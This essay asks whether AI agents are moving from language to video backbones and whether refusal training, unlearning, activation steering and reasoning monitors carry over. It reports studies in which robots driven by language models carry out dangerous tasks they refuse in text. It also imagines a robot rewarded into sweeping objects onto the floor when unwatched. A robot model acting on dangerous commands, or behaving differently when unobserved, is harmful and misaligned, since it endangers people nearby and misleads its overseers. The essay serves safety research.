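Faster-WAM's action expert never receives the instruction directly, yet the model succeeded in 90.9% of LIBERO-Plus tasks with reworded instructions, compared with 85.6% for π0.5. The video network may handle paraphrases well, or the robot may be inferring the task from the objects on the table without using the instruction, in which case new wording would not affect it. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different task.

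The label "WAM" isn't enough to tell whether a system is text-light. MOTUS, for example, combines a video generator with a vision-language model. According to Zhang and colleagues, the vision-language model produces the actions, which would mean MOTUS isn't text-light. Wang and colleagues instead describe a separate action network that can draw on the vision-language model, so MOTUS might still be text-light. An observer has to check which component produces the movements and what that component was built from.

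### Whether hybrids will win

Wang and colleagues call combining the two families' strengths a promising route. This makes practical sense because a home robot needs the strengths of both. A language model can supply facts, such as that a wine glass is fragile and that the guests arrive at seven, while a video model may be better at predicting how the glass will slide.

The measured gains from combining video and language models are small so far. When Wang and colleagues added a vision-language model to their best design that used a video network and an action expert, success on simulated tasks for a two-armed robot rose from 92.4% to 92.6%. Those tasks have short, clear instructions, so they required little from the language model. A fairer test would use instructions that require general knowledge, such as "clear away only the food that would spoil overnight."

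Adding video prediction to a VLA helped more. In the VLANeXt study, learning to predict a future image raised success on one group of LIBERO-Plus tasks from 87.7% to 90.3%, but nearly tripled the cost of training. In the same study, a cheap change that makes the robot's movements smoother produced a larger gain, to 93.1%.

Video models can also help language-based robots without becoming part of them. Kadam and Parsa describe DreamGen, which uses a video world model to generate artificial robot recordings for training other models.

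Hybrids seem more likely to succeed than pure WAMs, at least for robots that take orders from people, because developers can add a video component without giving up a language model's knowledge. Their success would be evidence of a change in training data and compute, but it would be evidence of a change in backbone only if a video-based controller chose the actions and the language model just translated the owner's requests for it.

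### The contest in games and computer use

Robots matter less for frontier AI than agents that work on computers, since the most capable general systems already act mainly through software. Video games are a useful intermediate case because they have moving scenes, like a robot's surroundings, but an agent plays them with a keyboard and mouse.

SIMA 2, which is built on Gemini, and Dreamer 4, which has no language model, represent the two approaches. SIMA 2 follows instructions in many games and can explain what it is doing, while Dreamer 4 plays only Minecraft, so their published scores aren't comparable.

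There is some evidence for each approach. Dreamer 4 outperformed the Minecraft agent that its developers built from Gemma 3, and Gemini models without special training did badly in SIMA 2's games, so knowledge from text was not enough for skilled play. But SIMA 2 learned from gameplay while keeping Gemini's ability to understand instructions, and Google DeepMind tested it in games it had not trained on. Nobody has shown that an agent like Dreamer 4 can do that.

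A fair comparison would use a game new to both agents, with equal recorded play for training and equal time to respond. It would include tasks that take an hour, with only the final goal given. The agent built on video might well win at jumping between moving platforms. It would be much more surprising, and more relevant to the abilities of frontier systems, if it won at running a trading post, which requires reading offers and remembering promises.

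Language models have an advantage in computer use because screens are full of text. An agent that handles refunds has to read a customer's complaint and the company's policy before it clicks anything. A video model would have to learn to read from the shapes of letters on the screen. It would also have less of a data advantage than in robotics, because software can record every click and keystroke at almost no cost, whereas data on a robot's movements is expensive to collect.

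A computer agent could still plausibly be built on video. Dreamer 4's world model needed the players' actions for only about 4% of its recordings. If the same held for office work, a company could train an agent on a huge collection of screen recordings and log the clicks for only a small part of it.

A video model can also act as the interface itself by generating the next screen after each click. This would make an impressive product, but it is a poor basis for planning. After a click on "Balance", the model might draw a convincing bank page, but it would have no access to the actual account balance. An agent that planned with such screens would have to distinguish the details the model had predicted from those it had made up. The useful questions are therefore whether an agent uses the generated screens to choose its actions, and whether those actions then work in real software.

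Unlike a text-light robot, an agent trained on screen recordings would also have to learn to write so that it could do tasks such as answering e-mails, even if no part of it came from a language model. It would therefore know a good deal of what people put into writing while still meeting the definition of a text-light agent.

Success by a video-based agent in computer use would be much stronger evidence of a shift than success in robotics. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that leading developers are moving off language backbones. The observer guesses that a video-based robot would have a 40% chance of passing all five checks against the best VLA if developers are moving, and a 20% chance if they aren't. Seeing a robot pass would then raise the observer's estimate from 10% to about 18%. For a video-based agent that is among the best at general computer use, the guesses might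 be 20% if developers are moving and 1% if they aren't. Seeing such an agent would raise the estimate from 10% to about 69%.

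## Testing whether present alignment methods work on text-light agents

Tests of whether present alignment methods work on text-light agents bear more directly than any other indicator on whether researchers should look for new methods. A WAM's win over the best VLA in a fair contest would make a shift away from text look more likely, but alignment researchers would need new methods only if the present ones stopped working. If refusal training, written rules and monitoring worked as well on a robot with a video backbone as on a chatbot, the whole industry could change backbones without creating much new work for them. If those methods failed, even a modest chance of a shift might justify looking for replacements.

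### How a transfer test works

A transfer test takes a method with a known effect on a language model, applies it to a VLA and a WAM of similar ability, and measures how much of the effect survives:

share surviving = fall in harmful actions by the agent ÷ fall in harmful answers by the language model

Suppose a method cuts a language model's harmful answers from 80% to 20%, a VLA's harmful actions from 80% to 50%, and a WAM's from 80% to 74%. The method keeps half of its effect in the VLA and a tenth in the WAM. The half lost in the VLA comes from moving from words to actions, and robots need new methods for that regardless of their backbone. Only the further loss, from a half to a tenth, results from giving up the language backbone.

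The agents need similar ability because a clumsy robot can look safe. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao et al., 2026) pairs each dangerous task with a safe one that needs the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a stove or on a tray. A robot that can put it on the tray has the skill to put it on the stove. The paper also records whether the robot reached the point just before harm became irreversible, even if it then failed. When told to push an object into a power socket, two VLAs succeeded about equally often, at 34% and 36%, but the first reached that point in 62% of attempts and the second in 46%.

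### Refusals in words and in actions

Language models refuse harmful requests much less often when the output isn't text. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave five models 15,401 harmful requests about images in two forms, one asking for an answer in words and the other for a point or box on the image, which a robot could use as a target. They adapted 164 of the requests from ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark of robot-safety constraints. One asks which object to put on a fast conveyor belt so that it rolls off and hits someone. On these 164 requests, the models refused 43.8% of the time when asked for words and 12.7% when asked for a point or box.

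*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) tested seven frontier models on controlling a two-armed robot. The models refused 73% of dangerous requests in text, but only 19% when they controlled the gripper in simulation. On the real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials. Missing information doesn't explain the drop. When the prompt listed the objects and asked for a plan in text, the models refused to put a lithium power bank in water in 68 of 70 samples. When they had the same list but controlled the gripper, they never refused. The test has only five tasks, each with one wording, and one task, stabbing a doll, isn't clearly harmful.

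All of these models could still read and write, so a shift away from text did not cause the loss. VLAs show little sign of caution either. Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on safe tasks only, and as the models got better at those tasks, they also got better at dangerous ones. On a real robot arm, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones.

The results of the broadest test that includes WAMs are less informative than they look. In *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 robot models 1,200 hazardous scenes made with image and video generators. Ten of the models, including the WAMs DreamZero, LingBot-VA and Cosmos-Policy, moved in every scene. OpenVLA stayed still most often, in about 4% of scenes. But the test counts almost any movement as unsafe, even pulling a knife away from a hand, and a robot trained on recordings of moving arms would probably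 move in nearly any scene. The test also can't show whether the backbone makes a difference, because π0 and DreamZero both moved in every scene.

None of these studies measured a language model's refusals before and after developers turned it into a VLA. PaliGemma, the backbone of the π models, is a base model meant for further training, not a finished chatbot, so it may have rarely refused requests to begin with. The results show that VLAs don't refuse, but not that they lost an ability to refuse. A direct test would start with a chatbot that refuses reliably.

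### Teaching a robot to stop

Robots can learn from demonstrations to refuse dangerous tasks. Chen and colleagues added recordings to the training data in which the robot starts towards a dangerous task and then returns to a safe position. On the real arm, π0's success at dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while its success at safe tasks stayed about the same. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly on pairs of safe and dangerous tasks that looked alike, which suggests that the robots had partly learned how dangerous tasks look without learning why they are dangerous.

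Yin and colleagues trained a robot model called WoG to stay still in hazardous scenes. The share of these scenes in which it moved fell from 98.92% to 9.67%, but its success rate on one set of ordinary tasks also fell, from 73.7% to 64.1%.

Refusal training seems to work best when its examples have the same form as the output. When Shayegani and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse in words only, its refusal rate on ASIMOV-2.0 requests for a box fell slightly, from 4.9% to 3.0%. With examples of refusing to give a box, the rate rose to 68.9%, although the training included nothing from ASIMOV-2.0. The model trained on those examples refused 97.2% of requests to harm people, but only 59.0% of requests to harm the robot and 64.0% of requests to damage property.

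*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested *unlearning*, a group of methods that remove unwanted abilities from language models, on the VLA OpenVLA-OFT. In each test, the original model started a forbidden task and the retrained model then took control of the robot. Without retraining, the robot finished the task 99.7% of the time. Three unlearning methods cut that rate to 50.6%, 31.9% and 12.2%, but the third pushed the robot's commands to their limits in every episode.

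Some of the retrained robots failed to finish only because they dropped the bottle they were holding. A chatbot can safely stop mid-sentence, but a robot needs a safe alternative to the task. Liu and colleagues taught their robot to hold still and keep its grip, which cut completion to 1.3% with no recorded drops. This only works where holding still is safe, so it wouldn't suit a robot holding a cloth over a flame.

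All of these successes involved models with language backbones. A WAM might learn to stop just as well, because the examples are movements, not sentences. But it could have more trouble applying the lesson to a new danger, because it has never read about why, for example, babies shouldn't have knives.

### Steering WAMs from the inside

Some alignment methods work on a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. These methods don't need the model to produce text, so they are good candidates for use on text-light agents.

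Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, tried one of them on three WAMs. They ran each model on clean camera images and on the same images with added noise, and used the difference to push the model back towards its normal state:

steering vector = average activations on clean images − average activations on noisy images

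new activations = old activations + strength × steering vector

A second version measures how far the activations are from a target at each layer and adjusts the push to match. The table shows success on simulated tasks with noisy images.

| Model | No steering | Fixed push | Adjusted push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

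Steering helped Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT a great deal but did not help LingBot-VA. Hong and colleagues had predicted this from the activations, which formed clearly separate groups for clean and noisy images in the first two models but overlapped in LingBot-VA. A safety method based on activations could likewise work on one WAM and fail on another. The gains for Cosmos-Policy may also be smaller on other tasks, because the researchers chose tasks on which its activations behaved similarly.

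Splitting the written instruction into smaller steps reduced Cosmos-Policy's success rate with noisy images to 0.7%. This was only one way of changing the prompt, but the result suggests that words may give people less control over a WAM than over a chatbot.

These experiments improved robustness, which is very different from changing values. Noise alters the whole image, so it is bound to affect a vision model's activations. But harm depends on what the objects are and who is nearby, and a WAM may not represent harm at all.

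Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, looked for signs of such a representation in three robot models with language backbones. They showed the models videos of robots causing accidents, such as kitchen fires. Activations in the vision and language layers changed sharply when the harm became visible, the action layers responded less, and the robots' first movements were mostly towards the danger. However, about two-thirds of the change in activations disappeared once Vo and Phung accounted for motion and changes in the picture, and they didn't check which way the robots would have moved in calm scenes. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a similar gap for ordinary instructions. Changing the instruction altered robot models' predicted actions, but the models still tended to go for the original target.

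### Comparing features in WAMs and VLAs

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's activations, using only a few of its thousands of *features* at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a gripper closing.

*Beyond Task Success* applied sparse autoencoders to four WAMs and three VLAs. It classed features as *memorised* if they were tied to particular episodes, *reactive* if they described the present, and *predictive* if they carried information about what comes next. In the part of LingBot-VA that generates future images, 53.2% of features were predictive, compared with at most 1.2% in any part of any VLA.

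That contrast is partly due to the models' design, because the VLAs have no part that predicts future states. In the parts that process the current image, the shares were 2.7% to 17.0% for the WAMs and 0.3% to 1.2% for the VLAs. The study counts VLA-JEPA as a WAM, although that model has a language backbone. The study describes its evidence as associative because it didn't test whether changing features changed the robot's behaviour.

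The study shows that sparse autoencoders can find describable features in WAMs. It didn't test whether they can find features that represent harm or deception, the ones an overseer would most want.

### Which methods carry over

In the table, "untested" means none of these studies tried the method on a robot with a video backbone. Other groups may have done so.

| Method | Best evidence so far | Status for text-light agents |
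|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in text | About a quarter survived when language models controlled a robot | Fails even with a language backbone |
| Safety rules in the prompt | Refusals of ASIMOV-2.0 requests for a point or box rose from 39.6% to 73.2% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but stayed below 5% in VisionReasoner-7B | Untested |
| Refusals taught through movements | π0's dangerous successes fell from 39.6% to 0.4% | Untested |
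| Unlearning | Partial success on a VLA, with dropped objects | Untested |
| Steering through activations | Large gains against noise in two of three WAMs | Carries over for robustness, untested for safety |
| Sparse autoencoders | Describable features in all seven models | Carries over as a tool, untested for finding harmful aims |
| Reading written reasoning | See below | Fails if the agent writes nothing |
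| Human preference ratings | No comparison in these studies | Untested |

On questions that invited social stereotypes, VisionReasoner-7B's written reasoning supported refusing 64.5% of the time, but the model gave a location in over 99% of its answers. A monitor that read the reasoning could have intervened, a chance overseers would lose with a model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

### Two experiments for the largest gaps

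The most useful experiment would compare refusal training on two robots that differ mainly in their backbone, such as the language and video versions in Wu and colleagues' VLANeXt study. Researchers could train both until they performed safe tasks equally well, then add refusal demonstrations for six of *HazardArena*'s seven kinds of hazard and test the robots on the seventh. That last test would show whether a robot had learned more than what certain dangers look like.

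The method would fail if the video-based robot got less than half the benefit that the language-based robot got. For example, dangerous attempts might fall from 60% to 20% with the language backbone and from 60% to 45% with the video backbone. The video-based robot would then get 15/40, or 38%, of the language-based robot's benefit. With 1,000 independent trials of each robot before and after training, the uncertainty range would be about 26% to 49%. The top of that range is just below half, so the result would count as a failure. Simulation makes that many trials practical.

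A second experiment would test whether steering works for harm as well as noise. Researchers would collect a WAM's activations on matched safe and dangerous tasks, compute a steering vector from the difference, and try it on new objects and new kinds of hazard. Testing on new objects would help show whether the vector represents danger or only a particular object, such as a knife. The method would fail if the activations couldn't separate safe from dangerous tasks better than chance, or if steering reduced safe and dangerous actions by similar amounts.

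### Adding a language model as a supervisor

Much of this work may be unnecessary if developers can attach a language model to a text-light agent. The language model would read each instruction, watch the camera feed and block dangerous actions. The robot's controller would not need to understand language, because the language model would judge what the robot was about to do. A WAM that generates video could also show the language model the expected result before the robot acts.

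Chen and colleagues tested such a supervisor on VLAs, using the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B. It caught 77% of dangerous tasks and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones, averaged over the seven kinds of hazard. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but missed every property hazard, a category that includes throwing away someone's valuables.

The robot tests by Sun and colleagues give another reason for optimism. When models agreed to put a can of compressed air on a burner, none of them mentioned pressure or explosion, although the same models raise these dangers when asked in text. A separate model whose only task is to look for danger might therefore catch what the acting model misses. But it would still have to recognise the objects, and two of the models mistook the doll for a bag.

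A supervisor of this kind could restore refusals without restoring insight into the agent's aims, because a separate controller would still choose the movements.

A good test would run the same text-light robot alone, with a supervisor that reads only the instructions, and with a supervisor that also sees the camera feed and the predicted video. The test should include dangers that appear only after the robot has started, such as a child reaching into the workspace. To pass, the supervisor with video access should stop at least 90% of dangerous actions in time and block no more than 10% of safe ones.

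To test for insight, researchers would need a robot with a known bad habit. They could reward it for clearing a table quickly, so that it learned to sweep things onto the floor when nobody was nearby. After watching the robot work with people present, the supervisor would predict what the robot would do alone. If the supervisor's predictions were no better than those of a language model that had never seen the robot, the added language would have given people a way to converse but no better understanding of the agent.

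## Setting triggers and deciding when to move research effort

Transfer tests can show whether present methods would fail on text-light agents, but a laboratory or funder still has to decide how likely a shift must be before it moves people. Moving too early takes researchers away from language models that need them, and moving too late leaves the new agents without working safeguards. The right threshold depends on how those two losses compare and how long the research would take.

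### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that the shift is under way. C_false is the cost of moving effort when there is no shift, and C_miss is the cost of staying put when there is one. Moving then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and staying put has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Moving is the cheaper choice when:

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives the threshold:

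p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a missed shift would do 5 units of harm and a false alarm 1. The threshold for moving is then a 1/6 probability of a shift, or about 17%. If the researchers estimate the probability at 10%, the expected harm is 0.9 from moving and 0.5 from staying, so they should stay. At 25%, it is 0.75 from moving and 1.25 from staying, so they should move.

The threshold depends heavily on a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so two people who agree about every indicator can still disagree about whether to move research effort. If a miss were only twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 33%. If it were ten times as bad, the threshold would be 9%, and an estimate of 10% would be enough to act.

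C_miss should include only the harm that research could prevent. If new methods would arrive in time to prevent only two-fifths of the loss, C_miss falls from 5 to 2 and the threshold rises to 33%, so starting late requires stronger evidence.

### Warning time and lead time

*Lead time* is how long research takes to produce usable methods after the decision to start. *Warning time* is the time between the trigger and the arrival of capable text-light agents. The expected warning time has to exceed the lead time for the methods to be ready when those agents arrive.

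The history of learning from human preferences gives one estimate of lead time. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train agents from people's choices between pairs of short video clips, and used about 900 choices to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Four years and seven months later, in January 2022, OpenAI made language models trained with human preferences the default in its API. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

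Researchers spent part of that time waiting for language models good enough to be worth training this way, so the research itself took less than the full period. But the count could also start earlier, because Knox and Stone published a method for training agents from human feedback in 2009. The 2017 agents had no language backbone, which is a reason to hope that preference ratings will be easier to transfer back to robots than written rules.

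Other methods reached users much faster. Anthropic published its method of training a model on written principles in December 2022 and released Claude in March 2023. But Anthropic already had the model, staff and software for reinforcement learning, and a group starting work on text-light agents would have few of these.

Moving research effort would also require people. A doctorate takes around five years, though an experienced machine-learning researcher might be able to switch fields in one. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of technical safety researchers grows by 21% a year. At that rate, a group of 30 would take 3.6 years to reach 60 unless it recruited from other areas.

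A reasonable estimate is that the research will take two years if existing methods need only adapting and five if researchers have to invent new ones. The early signs in previous sections give roughly six months to three years of warning, which is too little for a five-year programme that starts from nothing.

Some of the work therefore has to happen before the trigger:

warning time + head start ≥ lead time

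If a warning comes two years before a shift and the research takes four years, researchers need to have done two years of the work before the warning. The average warning time can also mislead. If half of all shifts gave five years of warning and half gave one, the average would be three years, but a programme needing two and a half years would still be late half the time.

### Where alignment researchers work now

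*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of 604 full-time technical safety researchers. Its table has no category for robotics or world models. The closest categories are safety in reinforcement learning, which has 29 people in three university groups, and brain-like AI, which has one person, Steven Byrnes. Together they make up about 5% of the total.

That figure is only a rough guide to the share working on systems other than language models. Researchers in other categories may do some of this work, and those studying reinforcement learning also work on language models. The analysis estimates staff numbers from websites, LinkedIn and published work, and readers questioned its low estimates of 40 for Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind. Probably less than 1%, or fewer than about six people, work on agents with video backbones.

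Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) finds a similar imbalance. It estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, the adjustment of existing models through further training, compared with 20 to 70 on reinforcement-learning safety and 1 to 5 on brain-like AI. Another 1 to 10 work on High-Actuation Spaces, an agenda based on the view that probes and steering will not transfer if future AI runs on a different kind of hardware, such as brain-like chips. Steering worked in two of three WAMs, but this doesn't settle the question because WAMs run on the same chips as language models.

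The review's staffing figures are also rough, because its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. One commenter found that the review had listed invented titles for a group's work.

Published papers show the same pattern. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They found 2,182 on AI safety, of which 72% concerned interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. None of their 19 categories of safety work is for robots or world models. But their count would miss much of the relevant work because it leaves out robotics conferences and puts research on the reliability of narrow systems in a separate class.

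Research on robot safety already exists. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) draws on more than 500 works from robotics, AI safety and related fields, although it describes the safety of embodied AI as "still in its infancy". A new programme could recruit from robotics, not only from language-model safety.

Funding priorities leave some room for such a programme. The scope of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes models that handle video and robotic actions. But Open Philanthropy's call for about $40 million of technical proposals in early 2025 listed 21 topics, with none devoted to robots or world models.

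### Whether to start before a trigger

The best argument for keeping researchers on language models is that the most capable agents are now built on them. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If that is right, each researcher who leaves stops working on a present danger to prepare for one that may never come.

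Researchers who start early could also choose the wrong design to study. A group that started early in 2026 might have studied agents built on Sora, just before OpenAI closed it. Language models may shorten the lead time if they become good enough to do much of the alignment research. They might also supervise text-light agents directly.

These are good reasons not to move many researchers early, but moving six would take only about 1% of the 604. Their tests would be useful even without a shift, since robots with language backbones already carry out dangerous requests that a chatbot would refuse. If the shift did come, the first six would probably add more than the next six, because they would find out which methods fail. We can also rely less on AI to do the research later if nobody has built the tests that would show whether its solutions work.

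Applying the decision rule to each stage separately can make this argument exact. In the table, the loss from moving 20 people unnecessarily is set at 1, and the other losses are in proportion, except that the first stage's loss is reduced by two-thirds because it also benefits today's robots. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | People added | Net cost if no shift | Loss avoided if there is a shift | Threshold |
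|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and a few transfer tests | 6 | 0.1 | 4 | 2% |
| Pilot teams | 20 | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Standing programme | 40 | 2 | 4 | 33% |

An estimate of 10% would justify only the first of the three stages. The full programme would have 66 people, or about 11% of the field as counted in 2025.

The test results could also change the later thresholds. If current methods work well on WAMs, missing a shift would do less harm, so it would take a higher probability of a shift to justify pilot teams. If nearly all the methods fail, the thresholds should be lower.

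### Triggers and responses

People can easily adjust a probability to fit a decision they have already made, so each stage also needs an observable event as its trigger.

| Response | Trigger | Source to check | How often | Reverse it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and a few transfer tests | None, start now | EU training summaries, technical reports and job advertisements | Every three months | Present methods keep at least half their benefit on two different WAMs (then keep only the monitoring) |
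| Pilot teams | A WAM beats the best VLA in a comparison that passes all five checks | RoboArena and new robotics papers | Every month | The best VLA wins an equally strict comparison, or two years pass without a second WAM win |
| Standing programme | A leading developer releases a general computer agent whose action-choosing part did not come from a language model | Developers' model reports | At each major release | The developer returns to a language backbone for its next two agents |

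Under the earlier guesses for robots, a WAM win of this kind would raise a 10% estimate to about 18%, just above the threshold for pilot teams. For the third trigger, suppose the chance of a leading developer releasing such an agent is 30% if there is a shift and 5% if there isn't. The release would then raise a 10% estimate to 40%, enough for a standing programme.

The response these events justify depends on the observer's starting estimate. An observer who began at 5% would reach only about 10% after the WAM win, and would need a second, independent sign of equal strength to pass 17%. Anyone using the table should therefore write down their starting estimate and work out which events would take them over each threshold.

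The release in the third row doesn't have to be one of the best agents, because waiting for that would leave a research programme little time. Even the earlier release might give only two years of warning, so the pilot teams and transfer tests need to come first.

Reversing a response should take more than one disappointing result. Researchers who change subject every few months finish very little, so a funder should close a programme only when the estimate falls well below the threshold for opening it. For example, a funder could start pilot teams at 17% and close them only below 10%.

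### How triggers go wrong

One announcement can set off several triggers if an observer counts every report of it. When NVIDIA previewed GR00T N2, an observer might have seen the preview, the DreamZero paper behind it and news coverage. Treating these as three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a 10% estimate to 47%, while treating them as one sign would raise it to 18%. Logging the original experiment behind each reading makes the repetition easy to spot.

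People can also move a threshold after seeing whether the evidence has crossed it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that AI companies act on the limits they would have set a few years ago. Its example is a hypothetical 2020 commitment to pause if AI showed signs of deception, and it argues that models have now met or nearly met such conditions. The proposal identifies a real problem, but someone writing the 2020 commitment today already knows what happened and can choose conditions to fit. Publishing a dated trigger in advance avoids this. If its owners later need to correct a mistake, they should give the reason, apply the new version only to later readings, and keep reporting the result under the old one.

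Job advertisements, funding rounds and demonstration videos belong in the log, but a laboratory should not start a programme because of them without a test result. Publicity can look like progress for months. A laboratory that had moved researchers because of OpenAI's robotics hiring in 2026 would have had reason to move them back by November, when OpenAI disbanded the team.

The opposite mistake is to wait for certainty. Someone who insists on a probability of 90% before acting is treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a missed shift. Few people who worry about AI would knowingly accept that ratio. Getting from 10% to 90% would also take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 81, which might not appear until text-light agents were in wide use.

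### Lessons from AI safety policy and flood planning

AI companies and governments have shown interest in rules with a similar form. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the basic version, in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. In Karnofsky's (2024) version, the developer also promises to delay deployment if necessary. According to the publication Transformer, these commitments closely resemble a proposal for governments to decide in advance which policies would follow from particular capabilities or harms.

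Like developers, alignment groups can decide how they will respond before the evidence arrives, but their research triggers have to fire much earlier. A developer can test its own model and hold back the release until the protections work, so it can set its threshold fairly close to the point of danger. An alignment group can't delay another company's release while it spends four years on research. It also has to rely on public evidence, which is usually less direct than a test of the model.

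Nobody is obliged to act on a research trigger. A funder could make a trigger more binding by setting money aside and naming the team that would receive it when the trigger fired. Otherwise, a group could watch its indicators for years and then have no budget to respond.

Flood planning deals better with long lead times. The Dutch dikes, dams and storm surge barriers built in response to the 1953 flood took about half a century to complete, according to ClimateChangePost. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for making such decisions when the future is deeply uncertain. Planners commit to some actions now and prepare a framework for choosing later ones, so the plan can adapt as conditions change.

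The method looks for *tipping points*, the conditions under which a present measure stops meeting its goal. Planners then map the measures that could replace it and the routes from one to another. The latest safe date for a decision is:

decision date = expected tipping point − lead time

Suppose a dike can cope with another 50 cm of sea-level rise and the sea rises by 1 cm a year. The dike will be too low in 50 years. If a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build, the decision is due in 20. If the rise speeds up to 1.5 cm a year, the dike will last only 33 years and the decision is due in three.

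A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought will need replacing when leading agents stop writing out their plans. If researchers expect that to happen in five years and a replacement would take four years to develop, they have one year to decide whether to start. If a set of robot tests and a trained team cut the development time to two years, they could wait two years longer before committing to a large programme and would have more evidence when they decided.

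But sea levels usually rise slowly enough for planners to revise the date as new measurements come in. An AI developer can replace a backbone between one model and the next, so a single release could move an expected tipping point from five years away to next year. Alignment researchers therefore have more reason than flood planners to start some of the work before they know when it will be needed.
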